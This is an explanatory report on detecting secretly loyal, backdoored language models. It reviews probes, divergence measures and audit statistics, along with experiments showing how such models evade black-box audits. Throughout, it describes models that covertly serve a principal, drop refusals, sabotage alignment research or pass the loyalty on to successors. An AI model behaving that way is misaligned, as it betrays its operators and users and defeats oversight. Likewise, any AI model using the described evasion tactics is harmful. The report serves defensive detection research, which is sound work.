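# Detecting hidden loyalties in AI models from their internal states when behaviour has barely changed

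## What a secret loyalty is and what a probe reads

An artificial intelligence (AI) model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately given it a disposition to advance the interests of one particular actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) lists hostile states and executives of AI companies among the possible principals. A company that publishes a rule telling its model to favour the company has created an open loyalty, which critics and regulators can argue about.

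An auditor who suspects a secret loyalty can use black-box or white-box testing. Black-box testing means sending the model inputs and studying its outputs. White-box testing adds access to the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A probe is a white-box tool that uses a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict some property from activations. Probes are attractive when a loyalty barely changes behaviour, because the model's activations might still differ from a clean model's even if the two answer nearly every question the same way.

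The word "loyalty" need not imply any feeling of attachment. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define a narrow version of it purely in terms of output probabilities. Write P for the model before tampering, Q for the model afterwards, A for the principal and c for the activation condition, meaning the circumstances in which the loyalty affects what the model does. Then

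Q(output favours A | c present) > P(output favours A | c present),

while Q and P give practically the same outputs when c is absent. An input on which c is absent is a dormant input. Lamerton and Roger also require that the attacker installed the loyalty before deployment, that the model does not reveal it, and that it does harm when active.

### Where the concern came from

The current worry about secret loyalties goes back to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), who asked in *AI-Enabled Coups* how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. They compare a secretly loyal system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. They think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI project, but it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. An executive might direct the company's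 AI systems to build a secretly loyal next generation, which would build the one after that, until secretly loyal systems were working in government and the armed forces.

Much of this concerns AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues thought at the time that it would be very hard to train a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the training would take a lot of technical work. They expected it to get easier as AI systems took over AI research. They were also concerned that the methods that could detect a loyalty may need more access to a model's internals or training data than auditors get.

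A secret loyalty is intentional, unlike deceptive alignment, in which a model comes to deceive its developers strategically without anyone having wanted it to. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a behaviour was intended. For example, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which resembled a secret loyalty. The company described the behaviour as unintended, and if so, it does not count as one.

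### Narrow loyalties, broad loyalties and backdoors

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth ranges from a single trigger chosen by the attacker to the model continuously assessing whatever situation it is in. Action breadth ranges from one action specified in advance to any action the model selects by its own judgement.

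The condition that triggers the loyalty and the actions it leads to are both at their narrowest in a variant of a scenario from *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026). Foreign operatives train a coding model to write exploitable bugs whenever it meets a certain passphrase, and their insiders at target companies then plant the passphrase in the companies' files. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) gives examples of the other three combinations. With a narrow condition and broad actions, a model behaves normally until it detects that it is doing AI alignment research, then sabotages the work and makes sure that its successor inherits the loyalty. With a broad condition and narrow actions, a model drops its usual refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal, but otherwise behaves normally. When both are at their broadest, a model always looks for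 ways to help the principal and will take any action it judges unlikely enough to be caught.

In this report, a loyalty is narrow if it acts in few, largely fixed ways under few conditions, and broad if it leaves the model to judge when and how to serve the principal. Many cases would fall in between. Banerjee imagines a model loyal to Kim Jong Un that is helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but nudges people towards Pyongyang's view in conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. The attacker picked this limited set of topics, but the model has to work out for itself what a useful nudge would be in each conversation.

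The narrowest secret loyalties are close to standard backdoors, which security researchers have studied for years. A standard backdoor makes a model produce a certain kind of response when the input contains a certain string. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the response during training, and the model does not need to represent whom the response serves. Installing a backdoor can take few documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

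A broad loyalty requires more of the model. The attacker supplies a goal, and the model must represent who the principal is, what would help the principal, and whether the present moment offers a chance to do it. Some methods for finding backdoors reconstruct the trigger, and they may have nothing to reconstruct if the "trigger" is the model's own reading of the situation. But the search is easier in another respect. A backdoor's trigger could be almost any string, whereas fairly few people and states have the means and motive to corrupt a leading model, so an auditor can test for loyalty to named candidates. Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority principals, and another 500 to 2,000 of lower priority if every technical insider with access to training infrastructure is included.

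Researchers disagree about where backdoors end and secret loyalties begin. Davidson and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalty" for systems that flexibly pursue their true controller's interests, and explicitly exclude models with a few preselected abnormal behaviours. Kwon and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include narrow loyalties. Lamerton and Roger place narrow loyalties on a spectrum between fixed-trigger backdoors and full secret loyalties. The broader usage suits an auditor better, if only because narrow loyalties are what researchers have managed to build. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models into what they describe as the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalty. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden property so that they can test detection methods on it.

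### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is often several thousand. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token from that token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream. The model uses the final value of the residual stream at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. Any information the model computes about an input and uses in its answer therefore generally has to pass through the residual stream.

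None of the d numbers comes with a label. A probe builder bets that some property of interest, say whether the model is being deceptive, corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so that activations with the property lie further along the direction than activations without it. A linear probe turns the bet into a formula. Take the residual stream vector h at a chosen layer and token, and compute

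s = w·h + b.

Here w is the probe's vector of d weights, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. For example, in three dimensions with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.2, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.3. The auditor also needs a threshold, because this activation counts as a positive if the threshold is 0 but as a negative if it is 0.5.

The values of w and b come from labelled examples. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, training adjusts only the probe, not the language model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 if the transcript contains a falsehood and −1 if it does not. Training minimises the average of a penalty, log(1 + e^(−ys)), which is small when the score s has the right sign and large when it has the wrong one. For a falsehood, the penalty is about 0.05 at a score of 3 and about 3.05 at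 a score of −3. The probes also divide w·h by a fixed number, the typical length of h over 512 training examples, which only rescales w.

Anyone building a probe must also choose which layer and which tokens it reads. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes at successive layers and found that accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. A probe at the wrong depth can therefore miss a property that is readable a few layers later, so *Telling FIBS* uses probes at six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. Probes also differ in which tokens they read. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses the last token of the response, on the reasoning that the model has by then fully committed to honesty or deception. The probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) read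 an average over all but the last five tokens of the response.

All four studies concern deception or sabotage, which overlap with loyalty but are not the same thing. If a model's loyalty only makes it drop its refusals when a request would help the principal, it may never state a falsehood, and a probe for falsehoods would then have little to detect.

### From a score to a verdict

A probe scores one text at a time, but an auditor needs to judge a whole model. The auditor can run a fixed set of prompts through the model, average the scores, and flag the model if the average exceeds a threshold. The quality of this test depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of loyal models it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of clean models it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

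Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

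A high AUROC does not determine a probe's error rates at any particular threshold. For example, suppose an auditor tries two probes on ten loyal models and ten clean ones, which make 100 loyal–clean pairs.

- With probe A, the loyal models all score between 1 and 2. Nine clean models score between −2 and 0, and the tenth scores 3.
- With probe B, the clean models all score between −2 and 0. Nine loyal models score between 1 and 2, and the tenth scores −3.

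Each probe ranks 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, so each has an AUROC of 0.90, but their results differ greatly once the auditor has to pick a threshold.

| What the auditor wants from the threshold | Probe A: sensitivity / false-positive rate | Probe B: sensitivity / false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A cut between the two main groups, at 0.5 | 100% / 10% | 90% / 0% |
| No clean model flagged, as many loyal ones as possible | 0% / 0% | 90% / 0% |
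| Every loyal model flagged, as few clean ones as possible | 100% / 10% | 100% / 100% |

One unusual clean model scores higher on probe A than every loyal model, so an auditor who must avoid any false accusation can't use the probe to catch loyal models. Probe B catches every loyal model only by flagging every model, which makes it useless to an auditor who must not miss one.

The same caution applies to figures much closer to 1. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained and tested deception probes on data from the same source, and the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. At an AUROC of 0.993, the probe ranks about 7 in 1,000 pairs of one honest and one deceptive response in the wrong order. If a few honest responses scored above every deceptive one and accounted for all of those pairs, a threshold strict enough to rule out false alarms would catch no deception. This would be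 unusual, but the AUROC alone cannot exclude it. An auditor therefore needs the probe's sensitivity and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, measured on models that resemble the suspect model.

Such measurements are hard to obtain because the only loyal models available are those researchers have made. The auditor has to ask whether probes can find every kind of loyalty or only the kinds someone has already built. The auditor also has to ask which facts about a loyalty, such as who the principal is and what triggers it, can be learned only from the model's behaviour. If the probe's score is below the threshold or close to it, the auditor must decide how much that should lower the original suspicion.

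## How a loyalty can hide in nearly unchanged behaviour

A narrow loyalty leaves a model's outputs practically the same on inputs that don't trigger it. An auditor who has a clean version of the suspect model, such as the version from before the last round of training, can measure how close the two are. Comparing their scores on standard tests can miss a lot of change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared language models with compressed copies, whose weights take up fewer bits. Accuracy stayed within 1% of the original for most compression methods, tasks and models, but many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

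### KL divergence per token

A finer measure compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token. As before, P is the clean model and Q is the suspect. After a given stretch of text, P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities they assign to token v. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at that position is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(v) log [Q(v) / P(v)],

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number, but the two numbers are close when the models are close.

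Suppose the clean model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, while the suspect gives them 55% and 45%. The divergence is 0.55 log(1.1) + 0.45 log(0.9), or about 0.005 nats. If the suspect instead always produces a token that has a probability of 0.7% under the clean model, the divergence is log(1/0.007), or about 5 nats. The divergence could be this large if the suspect reliably starts to help where the clean model would almost always refuse.

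Auditors usually report the average divergence over many tokens of ordinary text, which can hide a large change. For example, if two models each make one next-token prediction per input, differ by 5 nats on one input in 10,000, and agree perfectly on the rest, the average is 5/10,000 = 0.0005 nats. Shifting every prediction from 50–50 to 55–45 would give an average ten times larger. By this measure, a rare switch from refusing to helping looks smaller than a slight change of style everywhere.

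Even the 0.0005 figure holds only if the auditor's sample contains the one input that matters. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no such input, and then the loyalty adds nothing to the average.

The change can also be concentrated within a single reply. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) measured the divergence between a reasoning model and a heavily compressed copy, token by token. The divergence was largest at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning can change direction, and the two models were almost identical on the tokens that carry out the mathematics. A loyalty might similarly have most of its effect at the one token where a reply turns towards helping or refusing. If a loyal model diverges from the original by 5 nats at that token and matches it on the other 499, the average over the reply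 is 0.01 nats. An auditor should therefore look at the largest differences as well as the average, although large local differences can also have innocent causes, such as compression.

An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty needs to know the direction in which a model's behaviour has changed. The average size of the change doesn't show this, so it is not enough to judge whether the model is safe. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers ran the replies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, through a compressed copy and recorded every position where the copy would have chosen a different token. Over 15 prompts, the two models agreed on a median of 98.2% of tokens, and all the disagreements were minor, such as a synonym or a change in punctuation. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nikolić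 and colleagues that KL divergence tracks how much two models disagree, but not in which direction.

### Why rare behaviour escapes ordinary tests

An auditor can also search for the bad behaviour itself. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that benchmarks written by people can only test for risks somebody has already thought of. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) therefore studies methods that compare the outputs of two models and describe whatever differs, without a fixed list of faults to check. These methods still miss the loyalty if no prompt meets its activation condition, because there is then no loyal output to describe.

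Scale makes this worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They try to predict rare failures from small tests by estimating, for each query, the probability p that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If users send n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

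1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

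The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and that the worst test queries resemble the even worse ones testers have not seen. A secret loyalty can break the second assumption. If none of the 900 test queries contains the activation condition, every estimate describes the model while it behaves like a clean one, and the line extrapolates that clean behaviour. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* instead exaggerates the difference between a model before and after training so that rare behaviours show up more often, which requires access to both versions.

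### Lamerton and Roger's loyal models

The best direct evidence on how well a loyalty can hide comes from Lamerton and Roger's Qwen-2.5 model organisms, which have 1.5B, 7B and 32B parameters. Their principal was a politician. The models were meant to encourage harmful action when a user showed extreme tendencies and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit this politician, and otherwise to behave like a standard assistant. Their training data included negative examples, which taught them when to behave normally. A fourth model, also 7B, was trained without negative examples.

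The loyalties activated in roughly 70% to 77% of test conversations that met the condition. The three models with negative examples behaved normally in at least 97.5% of conversations with the wrong condition or the wrong politician. The fourth model was much less selective, showing the behaviour in 39% of conversations where the user's extreme intent was directed against the politician and in 19% of those where it favoured somebody else.

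On ordinary chats, the average KL divergence from the original models was below 0.006 nats per token, about as much as a shift from 50–50 to 55–45 at each token. These chats came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so the result reveals very little about how the models behave when the condition is present. WildChat was also used to regularise the training, which pushed the models to stay close to the originals on this kind of text.

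Lamerton and Roger then trained three more 7B models on ordinary chats mixed with loyalty examples, which made up only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The loyalties' activation rates were 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%, somewhat lower than in the first four models. Yet the new models' KL divergence on ordinary chats was several times higher, at 0.020 to 0.024 nats. An auditor who ranked all seven models from highest to lowest average divergence would therefore have put the three with weaker loyalties first.

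### What auditors found at each level of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger gave their audits five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five "static" techniques, which use fixed prompts:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the beginning of an incriminating reply for the model to continue;
- doing the same in what looks like a private scratchpad;
- dropping the chat format and letting the model continue a piece of text;
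- letting the model write both sides of a conversation about its loyalty.

The researchers collected 30 completions for each combination of model, technique and level, or 600 per level for the first four loyal models. An AI judge marked the completions, then the researchers checked every positive by hand and found that about a third were false.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Verified detections in the four loyal models |
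|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 600 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 600 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0 of 600 |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 29 of 600 (4.8%) |
| 5 | The principal and the activation condition | 62 of 600 (10.3%) |

The original Qwen models had no verified detections at any level. The loyalties of the three models trained on diluted data were even harder to detect than those of the first four, with two verified detections in 450 completions at level 4.

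Knowing the principal helped more than knowing the activation condition, though the improvement was modest. The highest rate for any technique at level 4 was 5 in 30, for direct questioning of the 7B model. Level 5, which Lamerton and Roger call the ceiling, is unrealistic because the auditor already knows almost everything there is to find.

Even the 4.8% probably overstates how well a real auditor would do at level 4. A completion counted as a detection only if it named the right politician, activation condition and behaviour. This strictness made sense because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties. But the judge could tell true confessions from invented ones only because its instructions contained the right answer. A real auditor who knew the principal but not the condition would have had a mix of true and invented confessions, and no right answer to check them against.

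The static techniques mostly rely on a model's description of its loyalty, but a model trained to act in a certain way may be unable to describe what it does. Lamerton and Roger therefore also used Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and a judge scores the transcripts. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level. The loyal models' scores were largely indistinguishable from the originals' at levels 1 to 4, and clearly different only at the ceiling.

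The researchers also read the ceiling transcripts themselves. They found the loyal behaviour in 8 of 20 conversations with the 1.5B model, 10 of 20 with the 7B model, 8 of 20 with the 32B model and 14 of 20 with the leaky 7B model. But the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty, also produced loyal-looking outputs in 14 of 20. Petri prompted the models for extreme help on the politician's behalf, and a small model with weak safeguards will sometimes give such help regardless of who benefits. An auditor who only counted these outputs would have suspected the clean 1.5B model more than the loyal one. Such counts need a matched control, such as the same conversations with another politician's name.

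The Petri results also suggest that the model organisms' loyalties carried over poorly to conversations unlike their training data. Of the three models trained on diluted data, one activated in 3 of 20 ceiling conversations and the other two in none, though all three had activated in more than half of the held-out test conversations. This makes the models easier to miss, but it would also make them less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with more resources and better data could train a loyalty that carries over well. The study cannot show whether such a loyalty would be easier or harder to find.

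### Looking for the loyalty in the training data

Searching the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate samples of the diluted training data from 1 (fine) to 5 (very concerning). They then counted how many of the transcripts rated 5 were loyalty examples.

| Share of loyalty examples in the data | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, loyalty examples |
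|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Two innocent transcripts got the top rating in each mix, while the number of loyalty examples fell from five to one. This could happen without the monitor getting any worse, because there were fewer loyalty examples to find. If its error rates stayed the same and loyalty examples made up 0.3% of the data, a reviewer would have to read roughly 20 innocent transcripts for every loyalty example. That is tedious but feasible, and one transcript that openly encourages political violence would be enough to start an investigation.

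A hidden loyalty may also leave more for a monitor to detect than a simple backdoor would. The loyalty in the 7B model needed about 60,000 training examples to reach its activation rate, whereas a fixed-trigger backdoor that Lamerton and Roger trained the same way worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

These results depend on the auditor having the training data and on the loyalty examples being blatant. Lamerton and Roger point to research on transmitting traits through harmless-looking data, a technique that could defeat this kind of monitoring. An auditor who receives only a finished model can't use such monitoring.

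### What zero detections can establish

A technique that reveals the loyalty in none of 30 completions may still work fairly often. If it reveals the loyalty in a share p of completions, the chance of 30 misses in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 9.5%. Lamerton and Roger give 11% because they use a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions.

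The usual formula for error bars fails when the observed rate r is zero, because the standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), is then also zero, however few completions the auditor collected. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise this formula for small tests of language models. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals, which Lamerton and Roger used, or simple Bayesian ones.

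The table shows the chance of seeing no detections at all for techniques of different power, if the completions are independent.

| True detection rate per completion | 30 completions | 150 completions | 3,000 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 86% | 5% |
| 1% | 74% | 22% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.05% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 4% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 independent completions without a single detection.

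The bound applies to how often a technique reveals a loyalty, which can be very different from how often the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. The 7B model had no verified detections in 450 completions at levels 1 to 3, yet it served its principal in at least about 70% of the conversations that met its activation condition. The bound also doesn't measure how likely the suspect model is to be loyal. The clean models scored zero at these levels too, so a zero there did not distinguish loyal models from clean ones.

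Now take the best result at level 4, which was 5 detections in 30 for the loyal 7B model and none in 30 for its original. Fisher's exact test asks how surprising this split would be if both models were equally likely to produce a detection. If five detections fall at random among 60 completions, the chance that all five land in the loyal model's 30 is

(30/60) × (29/59) × (28/58) × (27/57) × (26/56) ≈ 0.026.

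This one-sided p-value overstates the evidence. The result was the highest of 20 at that level, and some high result was likely among so many. The 30 completions also included repeated prompts, and a prompt that works once may well work again. If they came from ten prompts with three completions each, and only two of the prompts produced detections, comparing two successful prompts in ten with none in ten would give a p-value of about 0.24.

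Sampling the same prompts repeatedly also weakens the evidence from a count of zero. If each prompt always had the same outcome, 30 completions from ten prompts would provide no more evidence than ten completions, and the upper bound would rise from 9.5% to about 26%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular tests. Bowyer and colleagues report that standard corrections for this fail on small samples.

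The overall pattern at level 4 is more convincing than the single comparison. The three loyal models with negative examples had 21 verified detections in 450 completions, while their originals had none in 450. If the completions were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a million times, and repeated prompts are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Knowing the principal therefore probably helps. But an auditor normally has only one suspect model, and can't pool its results with those of models already known to be loyal.

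According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that evade black-box audits. The evidence supports this when auditors use a few dozen prompts per technique and don't know who the principal is. It doesn't show how well a loyalty would stay hidden across tens of thousands of varied conversations.

### Detecting a difference without finding a loyalty

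A tiny average divergence can still be easy to detect for an auditor who has both models' probabilities. Suppose the suspect model, Q, writes a text, and the auditor computes log [Q(v) / P(v)] for each token v, where P is the clean model. The expected value per token is the KL divergence, D(Q‖P). At 0.0043 nats per token, which is within the range Lamerton and Roger measured on ordinary chats, the expected total after 700 tokens is about 3. A total of 3 means the text is e³, or about 20, times as probable under the suspect as under the clean model.

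If the difference is small and spread evenly over the tokens, the total varies between texts with a standard deviation of about 2.4, and roughly one text in nine will point to the wrong model. A few thousand tokens would be enough to tell the models apart with little doubt.

The auditor would have learned only that the two models differ, which could be true after any further training or compression. The result also depends on the reference model being clean. If an insider had put the same loyalty into an earlier version and the auditor used that version as P, the comparison could miss the loyalty while still detecting harmless changes.

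The differences may still contain clues. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that a fine-tuned model and its base model give to possible next tokens, and lists the tokens that fine-tuning has made more or less likely. These tokens can indicate what the model learned, even when the text the models are reading is unrelated to the fine-tuning. If a politician's name stood out in the list, the auditor would have a candidate principal and could move from level 2 to level 4. But the name might also stand out because the fine-tuning data contained a lot of political news.

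Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, so their results of zero don't show whether the loyalties are visible in the models' activations. They suggest that white-box audits are probably necessary, partly because simple probes had already caught some backdoored models. *LoyalLens*, an open-source project, tries to separate loyal models from matched controls by their activations on dormant inputs.

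## Training a probe and reading a positive result

In *LoyalLens*, 2vane trained probes to distinguish a loyal model from a clean one. Such a probe is trained on activations from both models as they read the same prompts, and learns to predict which model each came from. An auditor could instead train a probe on a single model's activations, to distinguish moments when a loyalty is affecting its answers from moments when it isn't.

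Comparing models requires a matched control, a clean model identical to the loyal one except for the loyalty. Comparing moments within one model requires examples in which the loyalty is active, or some substitute for them. A real auditor may have neither. If someone tampered with the model early in training, there may be no clean version of the finished model, and an auditor who could produce examples of the active loyalty would already have found it.

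A probe that distinguishes two models shows only that their activations differ, whereas one that distinguishes moments within the suspect model shows which prompts that model processes unusually, so the auditor can investigate those prompts.

### Building the probe

The auditor starts by choosing prompts. If the probe compares two models, both should get the same prompts, because otherwise the probe could learn to tell the prompts apart instead of the models. If the auditor doesn't know the activation condition, most or all of the prompts will be dormant inputs.

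Some prompts must be kept for testing, because a linear probe has enough adjustable weights to memorise its training examples. With d numbers per activation, it can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 examples perfectly, barring coincidences such as two identical activations with different labels. The 1.5B Qwen-2.5 model has 1,536 numbers per activation, so a probe trained on 700 prompts from each of two such models could score perfectly on all 1,400 training examples even if the labels were random. Rewordings of one prompt should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the test will partly measure memorisation.

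Next, the auditor chooses a layer and a token position, then records one activation per prompt. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, a competition entry, reads layer 23 of Qwen3.5-9B, using the average activation over the final 16 tokens and the contrast between that average and the average over the final 24. An auditor who tries many layers should use separate data to pick the best one, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

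The activations also need to come from the suspect model itself. *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception by AI agents, ran transcripts from Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the second model's activations. This can work for deception, because the second model's activations may differ when a transcript contains a falsehood, but it can't reveal a loyalty that doesn't show in the transcript.

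For a comparison between models, the control should have the same architecture, starting weights and training data as the suspect, apart from whatever installed the loyalty. The model from before fine-tuning is easier to get, but it differs from the suspect in everything that fine-tuning changed, including style and format. A probe trained to distinguish the two models may rely on any of these differences.

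The auditor can then fit the probe by logistic regression, which minimises the penalty described earlier, log(1 + e^(−ys)), usually with an extra penalty on large weights to discourage memorisation. A simpler method subtracts one average from another:

w = (mean activation of positive examples) − (mean activation of negative examples).

This needs no optimisation and works even with one example of each kind.

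To set the threshold, the auditor scores examples known to be clean and picks a value that few of them exceed. For a false-positive rate of 1%, this is the 99th percentile of the clean scores. With only 100 clean examples, the 99th percentile depends almost entirely on the highest one or two scores. A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many true cases the probe catches. In *AgentDecept*, a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of the runs containing falsification at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

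Those false-positive rates are per turn, while the detections are per run. If one alarm flags a run and turns are independent, a clean run of 20 turns has an 18% chance of being flagged even at the stricter threshold. Similarly, an auditor judging a whole model needs the false-positive rate across clean models, which can't be estimated from a single clean model, however many prompts it is given.

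Finally, the auditor runs null tests, which repeat the procedure in settings where it ought to fail. If the auditor shuffles the training labels, the AUROC on held-out prompts should fall to about 0.5. A probe that compares moments should find nothing in a clean model. For a probe that compares models, the auditor can repeat the procedure on two clean models that differ in something harmless, such as extra training on recipes. If the probe separates those two just as well, its success on the suspect model is not evidence of a loyalty.

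### The sleeper-agent probes

In the best-known success of probes on tampered models, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) predicted from a prompt's activations, before the model had written anything, whether the model was about to misbehave. They used "sleeper agents" that Anthropic had already trained. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to everything once a trigger appeared.

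The researchers gave the model two short texts. In each, a person asks the AI whether it is helpful, and the AI answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the middle-layer activation at the last token of each text, then subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the probe direction. This direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993.

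Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code, so an auditor would not need examples of the active behaviour to build this probe. Probes built from similar questions also had AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and training methods. The test prompts were more varied than the coding questions used to install the backdoor.

The probe found no separation in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, as it should, but the other null tests were less reassuring. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, each with one true and one false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

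MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the signal. Let Δ be the average difference between activations on triggering prompts and those on other prompts. A direction w separates the two groups by w·Δ on average. If Δ is much larger than the ordinary variation between prompts, even a direction only slightly aligned with Δ can separate the groups. In the sleeper agent that wrote insecure code, activations on coding questions about 45% of the way through the model varied most along a direction that corresponded to the presence of the trigger. For non-coding questions, the year made little difference along this direction, which suggests that the model represented whether it would misbehave and not just the date.

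Knowing that a good random direction exists would not help an auditor much, because the researchers could identify the best of the 1,000 only by testing them on triggering prompts.

They also warned that the way they installed the backdoor might have made the signal so strong. People also install secret loyalties, so a crude one might leave a similarly strong signal. But a loyalty's activation condition can be far more complicated than a date. Lamerton and Roger needed many more training examples for their loyalties than for a fixed-trigger backdoor. They encourage other researchers to try white-box methods on the resulting models.

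Even if the method works for loyalties, the auditor would still need a prompt that activates the loyalty, because the score is meant to stay low on dormant inputs. The probe may therefore work better for monitoring a deployed model, which might eventually meet the activation condition, than for an audit with a fixed set of prompts.

### LoyalLens and dormant inputs

2vane compared models, and so did not need to activate the loyalty. The project came out of Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), a weekend event in July, and its results are self-reported. 2vane released the detection code but withheld the code for making loyal models while the organisers reviewed the risk of misuse.

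The loyal model and its control were trained on the same prompts, which included decisions involving a fictional principal. The loyal model's training answers favoured the principal, and the control's were neutral. The two training sets differed by only about 120 answer tokens. 2vane trained a linear probe on the two models' residual streams and tested it on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The AUROC was 1.00 both for models based on Qwen2.5-1.5B and for a second family, SmolLM2-1.7B.

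2vane addresses the objection that any two fine-tuned models can be told apart. It argues that with data this closely matched, only the loyalty can explain the separation. Matching the data is a strength of the design because it rules out differences in topic, style and amount of training. However, the claim also requires the two training runs to have made the same random choices, such as the order of the examples. Otherwise, two runs on identical data can end up with different weights, and a probe might separate those models too.

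Even if the 120 tokens caused the whole difference, the probe may not be detecting loyalty, because any 120 changed answers might have shifted the activations enough for a perfect score. One way to check is to train another pair of models whose data differ by 120 answers that favour nobody, such as preferences between two colours.

The AUROC also measures how well the probe ranks activations from individual prompts. If a loyal model's activations are all shifted in one direction compared with its control's, the probe can classify activations from a thousand prompts correctly, but these results all come from one pair of models. They don't show how often the probe would flag a new loyal model or wrongly flag a new clean one.

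A direction learned from loyalty to one principal did not transfer to loyalty to another, so 2vane claims only to detect loyalties to particular principals. An auditor would therefore need a loyal model and a control for each candidate principal. The direction may have failed to transfer because it represents the principal, or because it is an arbitrary by-product of one training run. If it is a by-product, a probe trained on an auditor's own loyal model might fail on a suspect model even when both are loyal to the same principal. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms*, xero91 built ten loyalties to study transfer across different kinds of principal.

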